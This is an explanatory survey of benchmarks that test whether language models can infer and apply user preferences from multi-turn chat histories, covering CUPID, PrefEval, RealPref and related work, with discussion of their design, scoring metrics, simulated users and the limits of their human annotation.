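# Benchmarks for inferring user preferences from multi-turn chat histories: design, metrics and known limits

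## What these benchmarks test

Benchmarks for inferring user preferences test whether a language model can use a person's past conversations to work out what they want, and then act on it. Each test item gives the model a record of past chats and a new message that leaves out something the user cares about. The model has to supply the missing preference from the record.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a researcher who uses a chat assistant to improve papers. The researcher has disagreed with one collaborator, Dr. Chen, about methods, so wants work for Dr. Chen to use only classical ones. Another collaborator, Dr. Park, favors computational methods, and the researcher wants work for Dr. Park to use them. The researcher never states either preference to the assistant. In one chat, the researcher pastes in a proof about scheduling a sports league and asks for a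 revision that Dr. Chen will read. The assistant tidies the proof but leaves in an appeal to computer simulations, and the researcher asks for a version without simulations or geometric intuition. Later, the researcher asks for help outlining the proof section of a paper for Dr. Chen's review, but doesn't mention methods.

A session is one self-contained conversation of this kind, and the history is the ordered set of earlier sessions that the model receives. The current request is the message about the outline. The target preference is the unstated rule that the answer should follow, here that every claim needs a full formal proof by classical means. Kim and colleagues know the target preference because their procedure sets it before generating the conversations. With chat logs from real people, a researcher would have to guess it from the same evidence as the model.

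### Extraction, selection and application

To write a good outline for Dr. Chen, the model needs three abilities. It has to extract preferences from the past sessions, which means turning a complaint about one proof into a rule general enough to reuse. It has to select the preference relevant to the current request, since the history may also contain sessions for Dr. Park in which the user expressed the opposite preference. And it has to apply the selected preference in its response.

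A model may do these steps in one pass or in a different order, for instance by finding the Dr. Chen sessions before reading them for preferences. Separating the steps is still useful because they fail in different ways. A model that extracts badly might conclude from the complaint that the user likes shorter proofs. A model that selects badly might write a competent computational argument that suits Dr. Park rather than Dr. Chen. A model that fails only at application can state the right rule but not follow it.

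CUPID partly separates inferring a preference from applying it. In the inference task, the model states the preference it infers, and in the generation task, it writes the response. Kim and colleagues also ran both tasks in an oracle setting, where the model receives only the sessions that share the target preference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of their ten models at inference, had an F1 score of 55.8 out of 100 on full histories and 76.3 on only the relevant sessions. (F1 combines how much of what the model inferred was right with how much of the target it found.) Roughly 20 points of the shortfall therefore came from trouble finding the right sessions. Most of the rest presumably came from trouble extracting the preference from those sessions, though some of it may be noise in the scoring.

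Applying a known preference was much easier than inferring one. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the target preference, its responses averaged 9.63 out of 10 for following it, compared with 7.16 when the model had to work from the full history. Length alone cannot explain the difficulty, because a CUPID history has only eight sessions and averages about 8,200 tokens, the word pieces in which models read text. The models tested date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

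### Explicit, implicit and contextual preferences

An explicit preference is one the user states outright. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. The paper's benchmark, PrefEval, pairs 1,000 preferences with questions on everyday topics such as travel, shopping and entertainment, and presents each preference in three forms, one of them explicit.

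The other two forms are implicit: the user shows the preference only through choices, corrections, reactions or asides. In PrefEval's shorter implicit form, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. In the longer form, the user mentions the preference in passing, in a single sentence of a conversation mostly about something else. The researcher in the CUPID example reveals an implicit preference by correcting the assistant's draft, which is perhaps the most natural way to reveal one in office work.

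A contextual preference holds only around a certain person, place, tool or activity, which Kim and colleagues call the context factor. In the request for an outline, the context factor is Dr. Chen. The preferences in CUPID are both contextual and implicit, a term that describes how the user reveals a preference rather than when it holds. Every CUPID session opens with a request that names its context factor, and at least one earlier session shares the current request's context factor and preference. A careful reader of the history can therefore solve the item.

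The dislike of jazz, by contrast, applies everywhere, including New Orleans, so a model working on PrefEval mainly has to find one relevant remark in a lot of unrelated chat. In the Dr. Chen case, it also has to choose between two contradictory rules. Distractors are parts of a history that are irrelevant to the current request or point to the wrong preference. The difference matters when interpreting a score because unrelated chat can bury the useful remark, whereas a session for Dr. Park, if the model relies on it, leads to what the user does not want.

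### Acting without a reminder

Users seldom say which of their earlier preferences apply to a new request, so an assistant that follows a preference only when told to check saves them little effort. Zhao and colleagues call applying preferences without a reminder proactiveness, and treat it as a separate ability from inferring a preference, retrieving it from a long conversation and following it once known. They wrote their questions so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. For example, if a user has said they dislike jazz, an ordinary list of things to do in New Orleans will violate that preference because it will include jazz.

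The researchers then compared responses to the question alone with responses when a sentence before the answer reminded the model to consider what the user had said about their preferences. On restaurant questions with ten turns of unrelated conversation in between, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, followed explicit preferences in 50% of its responses without the reminder and 98% with it. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the figures were 14% and 98%. The model could find and use the preference, but often did not do so without the reminder.

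Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved differently. The reminder raised its score from 7% to 91% at ten turns, but at 300 turns it scored 9% without the reminder and 5% with it. The failure at 300 turns looks like a retrieval problem, since prompting the model to use the preference didn't help. The same low score without the reminder can therefore have different causes, and adding the one-sentence reminder is enough to distinguish some of them.

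CUPID is less demanding on this point because Kim and colleagues prompted the models in the generation task to consider what preference the user might have, based on the earlier sessions. A CUPID score is therefore closer to a PrefEval score in the reminded condition. It measures how well a model uses the history when prompted to, not whether it would do so unprompted.

### Why assistants with memory need such tests

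These tests had little practical relevance when assistants started each chat with no memory of earlier ones. Commercial assistants now carry information from one session to the next, and their makers advertise this. OpenAI lists three aims for the 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current as time passes. In its example of following a preference, a user mentions being vegetarian, and ChatGPT should consistently take that into account in later chats. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported in June that the new system was going first to paying users in the United States, with free users to follow within weeks.

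Vegetarianism is among the easiest preferences to infer because the user states it outright and it applies at every meal. Much of what an assistant might usefully remember is more like the rule about Dr. Chen, where a wrong inference can last. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for moving stored memories from other assistants into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, observes that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant." Users who move their memories to another product may therefore transfer wrong inferences too.

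### How the task differs from its neighbors

Several older or adjacent benchmarks also involve long conversations or personal data, but a good score on one of them doesn't necessarily show that a model can infer user preferences.

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee et al., 2024) introduced LoCoMo, which mostly tests recall and comprehension of conversations that average 600 turns. A model answers questions about what happened, summarizes events and continues the dialogue, and it can do much of this without inferring how the user would like to be helped.

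*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests recall in chats between a user and an assistant, though one of its seven question types requires a response suited to the user. Its 500 questions cover details such as a new car that the user mentioned only in passing while asking about insurance.

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) gives models a person's past headlines, email subjects or tweets, has them write new ones, and scores the results by word overlap with what that person wrote. Three of its seven tasks involve predicting a choice instead, such as a product rating. None of the tasks includes a user's reaction to an assistant's work.

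*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can uncover hidden preferences by asking questions in the current conversation, without any earlier chat history. For example, a simulated visitor to Mumbai reveals an aversion to spicy food only after the assistant asks about dietary restrictions, so the benchmark largely tests whether the model asks the right questions early.

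### Simulated users, model judges and agreement

Most users in these benchmarks are simulated by a language model, which follows a written description of a person and an assigned preference. In CUPID, the simulated user scores each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 10 and hints at what is wrong with it, without stating the preference, until a reply scores 10. Simulation lets researchers control what the history reveals and how often. But simulated users are more patient and consistent than many people would be, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not fully represent real behavior.

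Language models also do much of the scoring. A response to an open request can satisfy a preference in many ways, so comparing it word by word with a reference answer would be useless. Researchers instead ask another language model, called the model judge, how well the response fits the target preference. In CUPID, the judge also receives a checklist that breaks the preference into yes-or-no questions. For Dr. Chen, one of these is whether all the proofs use classical methods.

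A judge of this kind is only worth having if it marks roughly as people would. The simplest check is the percentage of cases on which judge and person agree, but that number can flatter. Suppose two raters each mark 100 responses as following or breaking a preference, and they agree on 90. If both of them say "following" 90% of the time, luck alone would produce agreement on 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Cohen's kappa, the usual one for two raters, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

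$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the 90% here is a middling result. Krippendorff's alpha gives 1 and 0 the same meanings, and it also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings.

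Kim and colleagues used alpha to check a narrower kind of marking, in which a rater decides whether a preference covers a checklist item fully, partly or not at all. Three people rated each case, and their alpha was 0.467. GPT-4o, which does this job in CUPID, reached 0.769 against their majority vote. The higher figure doesn't show that the model is a better rater than a person. A majority vote smooths out individual slips, so it is easier to agree with than any single rater. The researchers had also dropped the items on which all three annotators gave different answers, since those had no majority answer to compare with. The 0.769 is good evidence that GPT-4o is close to the human consensus where there is one.

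## Choosing the preference and how the history reveals it

Designers set much of an item's difficulty before they write any dialogue, when they choose a preference, decide how the user will reveal it, write a request that depends on it, and pick what else goes into the history.

A benchmark needs preferences that a model can't satisfy by guessing. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives disliking fast food as a bad example, because a model can respect it through common sense alone. The paper's benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users with ten preferences each. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferences and was told to avoid clichés and include some unhealthy or unconventional tastes. Even so, one user in the paper prefers herbal tea and fresh fruit to sugary sodas and packaged sweets, and a model that leans toward healthy advice would satisfy her without reading the history.

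The wording of a preference also determines what counts as breaking it. A list of hotels that includes one large chain breaks the preference of someone who accepts only boutique guesthouses, but not of someone who merely likes them. Guo and colleagues therefore label every preference as relative, negative, exclusive or positive.

### How the user shows the preference

PrefEval holds the preference constant and changes only how the user reveals it. Zhao and colleagues start from an explicit sentence, such as "I don't enjoy games with pixel art graphics," and use Claude models to turn it into two implicit dialogues. In the choice-based dialogue, the user asks for a video game, and the assistant suggests Undertale, Stardew Valley, Celeste and Horizon Zero Dawn. The user picks Horizon Zero Dawn and says only that the others don't appeal. The assistant has described all three rejected games as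 having pixel art, so a model can infer the preference from what they share.

In the other implicit form, the user mentions the preference in passing during a dialogue of four to eight turns about something else. For example, an elementary school librarian plans a reading event and then a trip to a bookstore, and mentions wanting a café with gluten-free snacks because of a severe intolerance. Zhao and colleagues assigned such personas at random. They kept the remark brief because a long conversation about the preference would keep repeating it and make the task easier.

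Guo and colleagues object that both of these forms still contain a stated preference. They cite the librarian's remark and a user who turns down documentaries because they "don't really interest me." They would group the aside with the explicit forms.

They are right about the asides but only some of the choices. The user who avoids pixel art gives no reason. But in another dialogue, the user turns down peanut butter cookies and says they would rather avoid anything with peanuts. In a third, the assistant reveals the preference by calling a salad bar "a great gluten-free choice."

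A training experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on explicit preferences alone and then tested it on implicit ones. On restaurant questions, its accuracy rose from 2% to 55% for asides but only from 4% to 14% for choices. On hotel questions, it rose from 15% to 74% for asides and from 11% to 52% for choices. The larger gains for asides fit the expectation that training on stated preferences helps most where the user still states one.

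Users in RealPref express preferences in four ways, two explicit and two implicit. One user avoids gym routines, which she finds monotonous, and would rather dance at community events. In a direct statement, she tells the assistant this in her first message. In a contextualized mention, she asks for cheap weekend activities and states the preference a turn later. In a stylistic expression, she avoids words such as "like" and "prefer," and says she has never understood how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. In experience feedback, the evidence spans two or three sessions. She asks for help starting a gym routine, then returns to say that she joined a flash mob dance group on a whim and enjoyed it more than any gym session.

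Guo and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to write experience feedback so that no single session would reveal the preference. In this example, the second session nearly reveals it by itself. In the stylistic version, the user also effectively states her preference, though in different words, when she says she would rather laugh her way through someone else's footwork than count reps in a gym mirror.

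An implicit preference can also be too faint for anyone to infer, in which case a low score would not be evidence of a weak model. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues gave people only the relevant conversation and a multiple-choice question. They answered 98% of questions correctly for stylistic expression and 96% for experience feedback. These figures are somewhat inflated because the options leak information. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose correctly 56% of the time without any conversation, when chance would give 25%. True-or-false questions leaked much less, and on those the same model scored 55% without the conversation, against 50% for chance, and at least 95% with it. A model can therefore pick up the hints when it sees them in isolation.

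Models found indirectly expressed preferences harder to use in a full history. Guo and colleagues had models answer from histories of about 37,000 tokens, with no reminder to consider preferences. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best on direct statements, worse on contextualized mentions and worst on the two implicit types. The differences between these three levels were statistically significant on all three of the judge's rating scales, but the difference between the two implicit types was not.

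Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did significantly better on direct statements than on any other type, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no consistent pattern. Guo and colleagues suggest that the latter two seldom look for preferences when they write freely, so the user's phrasing has little effect. A model with similar scores across the four types may therefore be ignoring both explicit and implicit preferences rather than handling both well.

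Some benchmarks include evidence of preferences from outside ordinary conversation. *MPT*, the benchmark in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026), uses a record of past tool calls, which are requests an assistant sends to other software. The model must infer a general preference, for example about cost, and use it to fill in a value missing from the user's new request. *CUE-Mem* (2026) adds images and audio to the conversations.

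In MemPABench, the benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a simulated user responds to the assistant being tested. This is closer to real use, where an assistant can learn when users correct its own mistakes. But two assistants may face different histories, which makes their scores harder to compare.

### Requests that a generic answer gets wrong

Questions throughout PrefEval, like the one about New Orleans, are designed so that a generic answer would probably violate the user's preference. For example, a user who finds historic hotels old-fashioned asks where to stay in Rome, and one who avoids floral patterns asks for spring dresses.

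Zhao and colleagues enforced the rule by filtering. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote about 10,000 pairs of preferences and questions. Labelers discarded questions that contradicted the preference, already agreed with it or lacked the information needed to answer them. The researchers also had five models answer the questions without seeing the preferences, and prioritized pairs where the answers violated the preference most often. About 3,000 pairs remained, and the researchers picked the final 1,000 by hand.

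Because of this filtering, a model that ignores the history will fail most items and score close to zero, so a high score is unlikely to be luck. RealPref follows the same rule, and Guo and colleagues stress that the question must not hint at the preference. If a user wants unlimited sick days, the question can ask for a suitable employer in Seattle, but asking which companies have the most generous sick leave would give the answer away.

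The drawback is that most requests to an assistant involve no such conflict. The user who dislikes jazz may want a packing list for New Orleans or a translation of an email from the hotel, and a good assistant would just provide it. PrefEval consists of conflicts chosen because models often get them wrong, so a score of 10% does not mean that a model would disappoint its users nine times out of ten.

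PrefEval also would not catch a model that brings up jazz in the packing list. In its comparison of benchmarks, *PairPref* (2026) lists PrefEval as testing whether a model follows a preference but not whether it can refrain from using one.

The rule also affects which preferences make it into the benchmark. A generic answer can easily violate a restriction but can hardly violate a mild liking, so many of PrefEval's published examples involve things the user avoids, refuses or fears. These preferences vary widely in importance. A model is penalized no more for ignoring a user's severe peanut allergy when suggesting authentic Thai restaurants than for recommending a floral dress to someone who doesn't want one.

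### How far the evidence lies from the request

If a chat history shows that a user dislikes historic hotels and the user then asks about hotels in Rome, a search program can find the relevant passage because both concern hotels. In an embedding search, a model converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning, and the program returns the passages closest to the request. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIBE-BENCH* that earlier benchmarks, including PrefEval, typically allow this shortcut.

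PrefEval's results partly support them. When given a reminder, Claude 3 Haiku followed 29% of the preferences that users had mentioned as asides in histories of about 100,000 tokens. Searching the history for the five exchanges most similar to the question and adding them to the prompt raised this to 45%, but the model still failed on more than half of the items.

Search becomes less useful as the hints become less direct. Guo and colleagues compared it with Mem0, a system that extracts and condenses memories from past sessions. Qwen3-235B wrote the responses in both cases. On a five-point scale for recognizing the preference, both methods scored about 4.5 for direct statements. For experience feedback, search fell to 3.7 and Mem0 only to 4.3. Part of Mem0's advantage may come from GPT-5 mini, which processed the memories and could interpret the hints before Qwen3-235B saw them.

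Designers can prevent this shortcut by discarding items in which the evidence resembles the request. For *Locomo-Plus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of early remarks and later questions, then removed the pairs that were too similar in wording or meaning. After people checked the rest, the researchers inserted them into the long conversations of LoCoMo, the recall benchmark. In their example, a user preparing for an important exam wants to minimize distractions, and much later asks whether to start a popular new TV series. The question has little in common with the earlier remark, but anyone who remembers the exam will see the conflict.

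Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72% on LoCoMo's original questions and 26% on the new ones. GPT-4o scored 21% when it read the whole conversation, and at most 16% when it used only the five passages returned by an embedding search. Newer memory systems have closed much of this gap, so the early scores did not show a lasting limit. *JustMem* (2026) reports 63% on LoCoMo-Plus, about twice the score of the best competing system in its comparison. *T-Mem* (2026) reports a drop of only about five points between the two benchmarks.

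A benchmark can also test a preference that the user never expressed but that their other preferences make likely. RealPref includes three of these for each user. For example, one user likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional makeup, and RealPref infers that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent films. Models did worse on these inferred preferences than on expressed ones, but the correct answers are also less certain, since many people with adventurous tastes in food enjoy blockbusters. Guo and colleagues checked that each inference was reasonable, which is weaker evidence than a user's own statement.

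VIBE-Bench goes further by linking evidence to preferences only through psychological theory. In one task, the user's past chats describe incidents at work that reveal a personality trait. The user then describes a distressing event, and the model has to respond with a strategy for handling emotions that suits the trait. Jiang and colleagues drew on research into how personality relates to emotion regulation to make a table of suitable strategies. The table lists acceptance or reappraisal (looking at the event in a different way) for a very open person, and avoidance or suppression for a very neurotic one.

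In the other task, the model judges whether the user's hobbies match the interests that a standard theory associates with their job. The chats for both tasks appear in the same history, so evidence for one task is a distractor for the other.

To check that they had removed the shortcut, Jiang and colleagues compared each request with the most similar thing the user had said earlier. The similarity was close to zero, well below that of the earlier benchmarks they measured. They then tested six models without any history and with several ways of supplying it:

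| What the model received | Chose the intended strategy | Judged the job match correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| No history | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Passages from a similarity search | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Summary of the user | 24.2% | 62.2% |

With only 128 test items, the differences in the strategy column could easily be noise. There is little sign that the history helped with strategies, though it helped somewhat with the job question. Training on examples raised accuracy on the job question to 84% but left accuracy on strategies at 18%.

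Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to inferring the preferred strategy from the user's trait. When they added the preferred strategy to the history, trained models chose correctly every time. When they supplied the trait and the model only had to infer the strategy, accuracy was between 57% and 68%.

However, this step depends on a table of links that the models never saw. When the researchers had GPT-5 mini work out the links from the data, the result differed markedly from theirs. A model can therefore score badly because its answer about what an anxious person needs differs from the designers' answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the links describe tendencies in populations rather than facts about individuals, and that they should not override what a user says. The researcher who writes for Dr. Chen at least rejects a draft, but the users in VIBE-Bench never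 reveal how they like to handle distress. Low scores on this task are therefore weak evidence that a model would miss a preference its user had shown.

### What fills the rest of the history

PrefEval's filler comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations between people and 25 language models. Zhao and colleagues usually put the preference at the start and the request at the end, and insert unrelated exchanges between them to make histories of up to about 100,000 tokens. They can therefore vary the length without changing the preference or the request. But because the filler comes from many different people, the history does not read like one believable person's conversations, and it seldom contains anything that seems as relevant to the request as the remark about jazz.

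A history's difficulty depends on its arrangement as well as its length. When Zhao and colleagues varied the preference's position in a 100-turn conversation, two Claude 3 models followed it least often when it was near the middle. Guo and colleagues compared two RealPref histories of 142,000 tokens, one with unrelated chats scattered among the user's own sessions and one with most of those chats moved to the end. Scores fell further with the chats at the end, although the drop was statistically significant on all three rating scales only for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

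Zhao and colleagues also tried adding a contradictory preference before the original one as a distractor. Surprisingly, Claude 3 Sonnet then followed the original more often than when they added an unrelated preference. They suggest that two remarks on the same subject draw more of the model's attention to it. But the original always came later, so a model that followed the later of the two contradictory preferences would have been right every time.

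That rule would fail in CUPID, where the preferences for Dr. Chen and Dr. Park both remain valid. *HorizonBench* (2026) instead includes the user's earlier preference as a distractor among the possible answers after the user has changed their mind.

### The main benchmarks compared

The table below also includes PersonaMem, which tests preferences that change over time. *MemFold* (2026) describes its format as multiple-choice questions about long conversations.

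| Benchmark | Form of preference | History length | Source of dialogue | Output scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Contextual, shown through feedback on drafts | 8 sessions, about 8,200 tokens | Language models, with human checks | Inferred preference; response |
| PrefEval | Explicit statement, choice among options, or aside | Up to about 100,000 tokens | Language models, with real chats as filler | Response; choice among four options |
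| RealPref | Two explicit and two implicit types | About 2,000 to 247,000 tokens | Language model | Response; multiple choice; true or false |
| LoCoMo-Plus | Implied goal, state, value or cause | LoCoMo conversations, about 600 turns on average | Language models, with human checks | Whether the response respects the implied constraint |
| VIBE-Bench | Inferred from personality or occupation | 2 to 4 sessions | Language models, with a hand-checked test set | Strategy and response; job match |
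| PersonaMem | Changing preferences | 32,000 or 128,000 tokens in the versions that *MemFold* uses | Generated from user profiles | Multiple choice |
| HorizonBench | Preferences that change after life events | More than 100,000 tokens | Generated, with human survey data as a guide | Choice among options that include the old preference |
| MPT | Implicit in past tool calls | Several sessions | Existing dialogue collections | Missing values in a tool call |
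| MemPABench | Preferences about how the assistant interacts, shown through reactions | Many sessions | Simulated user talking to the tested assistant | Whether the assistant selects the preference and acts on it |

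## Writing the chat histories and checking them by hand

CUPID's 756 items come from 252 invented people, three for each. Language models wrote almost everything in them, including the people, their preferences, the requests and both sides of every conversation. Hired annotators then checked parts of the result, and the researchers revised about 9% of it. Kim and colleagues call the benchmark "human-curated" because of this last stage.

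### From a persona to a storyboard

Kim and colleagues began with PersonaHub, a public collection of one-sentence descriptions of invented people. A few occupations dominate the collection, so they chose 115 occupation words by hand and sampled descriptions that contained them. They added a career level, two personality traits, two personal values and a decision-making style to each description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote most of the benchmark, then expanded each description into six sentences about the person's job, wants, fears and habits.

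Claude then invented eight context factors for each persona and attached a preference to each factor. It wrote a backstory first, so that the preference would come from something in the person's life. Marco Santos, for example, is a junior cartographer in Barcelona. When Dr. Elena Martí is involved, he wants at least three textbook principles to support every innovation he proposes.

Two of the eight factors form a contrasting pair, similar to each other but with incompatible preferences. For example, a chemistry teacher named Marcus Chen wants slides for his regular class to rely on demonstrations and animations. For his advanced class, he wants full written explanations, with any pictures reduced to small diagrams in the corners.

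The prompt ruled out preferences that someone could guess from the factor's name, but Claude still wrote some. For example, one amateur astronomer wants explanations for "Family Stargazing Night" to include stories and personal connections, which many models would include for a family audience anyway.

Next, Claude wrote a storyboard of 13 sessions for each persona. It wrote all 13 at once so that they would follow a coherent order. Each session has a situation and an opening request that names a context factor, and the last session supplies the current request. Four of the 12 earlier sessions involve the same context factor as the current request. The user holds one preference in the first two of these and an opposite one in the last two, and the story gives a reason for the change. Another two sessions involve the other factor in the contrasting pair, and the remaining six involve different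 factors.

For example, in an early session about reviewing journal manuscripts, one of CUPID's research psychologists wants all the methodological flaws addressed first. By the time of the current request, the psychologist wants the review to emphasize theoretical contributions and present the flaws as opportunities for future research.

Claude often revealed the preference in the opening request, so the researchers had it write every request twice, first with the preference and then without it, and used the second version.

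### Simulating the conversations

GPT-4o played the user, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, played the assistant. GPT-4o hinted at what was wrong with each reply until one earned 10 out of 10. It worked from the preference's checklist and could raise only one unmet item per message, though it could also mention items the reply had satisfied.

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a weak assistant, an 8B model (one with about eight billion parameters), because a strong one might satisfy the user on its first or second attempt and leave few corrections to learn from. They expected the weaker model to need more turns, each giving the user another chance to hint at the preference. They also limited its replies to six sentences to keep the histories short. The finished dialogues average 6.4 turns and about 920 tokens.

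This provides plenty of evidence, but it also means the user is correcting mistakes typical of a small model from 2024. A current assistant would probably make fewer and subtler mistakes, so its users' logs might contain less evidence of their preferences.

After giving a score of 10, the simulated user sends one more message, which alludes to every checklist item it has not yet mentioned. Kim and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic, since conversations with an assistant normally end with the assistant's message, but they found it necessary because parts of the preference otherwise went unmentioned. Real users have no reason to send such a message. Someone who gets a satisfactory proof will usually leave without replying, so the chat history won't show what they liked about it but never had to ask for.

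The hints can also be rather direct. In the Dr. Chen session, the user's first correction contains the phrase "geometric intuition," which also appears in the target preference. A model could get credit for that part of the preference by copying the phrase. When GPT-4o later searched the dialogues for hints, it rated how implicit each one was on a seven-point scale, but Kim and colleagues do not report the ratings.

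### Three histories from one storyboard

A CUPID history contains eight earlier sessions and the storyboard has 12, so the researchers remove four. Which four they remove determines the type of item. Every type keeps two sessions that show the target preference, and the types differ in the other six:

| Type | Current factor, target preference | Current factor, opposite preference | Contrasting factor | Other factors |
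|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Consistent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Contrastive | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Changing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In CUPID, the current context factor appears in two of the eight sessions of each consistent or contrastive item, and in four of the eight sessions of each changing item. The benchmark has 252 items of each type, one per persona.

This design allows a cleaner comparison than real chats could. A persona's consistent and contrastive items have the same request and the same two useful sessions. They differ only in the other two sessions, which are unrelated in the consistent items and misleading in the contrastive ones. If a model scores lower on contrastive items, the misleading sessions are the likely cause.

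Changing items are harder to compare with the rest. According to the appendix on building the items, the consistent and contrastive histories keep the user's original preference and drop the sessions where it changes. In changing items, the new preference is the target, so the same request has opposite correct answers in different items. This is a useful safeguard because a model that ignored the history and always gave the same answer could not be right on all three types of item.

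But it also affects where the useful sessions are. The four sessions about the current factor are placed at random among the 12, but the two with the original preference always come before the two with the new one. If every arrangement is equally likely, the sessions showing the target preference have an average position of 3.3 out of eight in consistent and contrastive items, and 6.3 in changing items. A model that relies mostly on recent sessions will do better on changing items even if it isn't skilled at tracking change. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why most of their models scored highest on them.

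Reusing the storyboards also makes the benchmark less varied than its size suggests. The 756 histories contain 6,048 sessions, but at most 3,024 of these are different, and they lead to only 252 different requests. Anyone calculating a margin of error for a CUPID score should treat the three items from one persona as related rather than independent.

### What "human-curated" means

Kim and colleagues wanted people to confirm that each item was solvable (the earlier sessions express the preference), challenging (the current request does not) and realistic. Annotators had four tasks for each persona. In three, they checked whether the sessions expressed the current preference, the contrasting one and the earlier one that the user had given up. In the fourth, they checked whether the current request revealed the current preference.

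The annotators came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, and each had to pass a qualification task. GPT-4o first extracted the user messages that might hint at each checklist item. The annotators saw the item next to those messages, without the rest of the history, and marked whether the messages expressed or hinted at it. For the fourth task, the annotators saw only the request.

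Two annotators performed each task, but Kim and colleagues give two different rules for handling disagreements. In the main text, a preference counts as expressed if at least one annotator marked it. In Appendix E, the researchers revised the messages whenever at least one annotator thought that any checklist item was missing. If only one annotator thought a message hinted that all proofs should use classical methods, the item would pass under the first rule, but the researchers would have revised the message under the second.

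The 9% figure is more reassuring under the stricter rule, because both annotators then judged the other 91% of items sound. Under the looser rule, an unknown share of that 91% passed even though one annotator objected.

The looser rule seems to fit the 9% revision rate better. A preference has 2.9 checklist items on average, so two annotators make about 15 judgments per benchmark item, including those on the request. If a single objection had been enough to trigger a revision, a 9% rate would mean that annotators objected in only roughly one judgment in a hundred. That's possible, but paid annotators rarely agree so well. When other Prolific workers judged whether preferences covered checklist items for CUPID's scoring metric, their agreement was only moderate.

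The annotator numbers are also inconsistent. Four tasks for each of 252 personas make 1,008 tasks, or 2,016 judgments of whole tasks if two people do each one. But Kim and colleagues also report that 252 annotators performed 16 tasks each, which would make 4,032, twice as many. Either each task had four annotators or one of the reported numbers is wrong. Each annotator took about half an hour in total, or a little under two minutes per task.

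If the annotators were careful, these checks establish that someone who already knows the preference can find signs of it in the history, and that the request doesn't reveal it. This rules out items that no model could solve because the history lacks evidence, and items that a model could solve from the request alone.

The hand checks do not show that a person reading the eight sessions would infer the preference, because a hint is much easier to recognize when the answer is next to it. An annotator who sees the question "Do all proofs use classical methods?" beside a user's request for a more formal derivation may reasonably say that the request hints at the preference, but someone who sees only the request might conclude that the user wants more rigor and never think of classical methods. No one checked whether the history supports some other preference just as well.

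The evidence for realism is even narrower. Annotators rated how realistic it would be to ask an AI assistant each of the current requests, and the average score was 4.08 out of 5. They did not rate the realism of the preferences or the conversations.

### Whether people can solve the items

Kim and colleagues report no human score on CUPID, so it's hard to judge how poor Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 score of 55.8 is. A careful person might score 90, or might score only 60 because the target preferences contain details that the hints don't settle. A human score would not be hard to obtain, since a history of 8,200 tokens is roughly 6,000 words, or about half an hour of reading.

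Other benchmarks have a better reason for not measuring human performance. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), which introduced PersonaMem, explains that its contexts are too long for people to read. Instead, three volunteers reviewed the questions and answers alongside the relevant conversations. They rated 97.8% of the answers correct, but agreed that the response marked as best was better than the alternatives in only 90% of cases. The volunteers also knew the intended answers in advance, so the study has the same limitation as CUPID's.

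*BASIS* (2026), a benchmark about meeting needs beyond explicit instructions, came closer to checking inference by having annotators rate from 0 to 5 how well a reader could infer each scoring criterion from the context alone. Most criteria averaged at least 4, but annotators saw the criteria while rating them, so hindsight may have raised the scores.

Annotators provide a stronger check when they can't see the official answer. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, had annotators answer the questions from the relevant evidence, then compared the majority answer with the official one. On 27 items, the majority contradicted the official answer or was unsure. Two other people then worked out those answers independently, and the researchers reworded seven items that proved ambiguous. CUPID could do the same by asking people to write down the preference they infer and scoring it the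 same way as a model's.

At least one benchmark built from many simulated sessions does have a human score. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on a remembered preference, checks it or updates it as the evidence changes. People picked a suitable reply from four options 92% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This shows that people can recognize good behavior in such dialogues. It is weaker evidence that they could infer a preference like Dr. Chen's, because they chose from a list and because Dey and colleagues had used an earlier survey of people's choices to define suitable replies.

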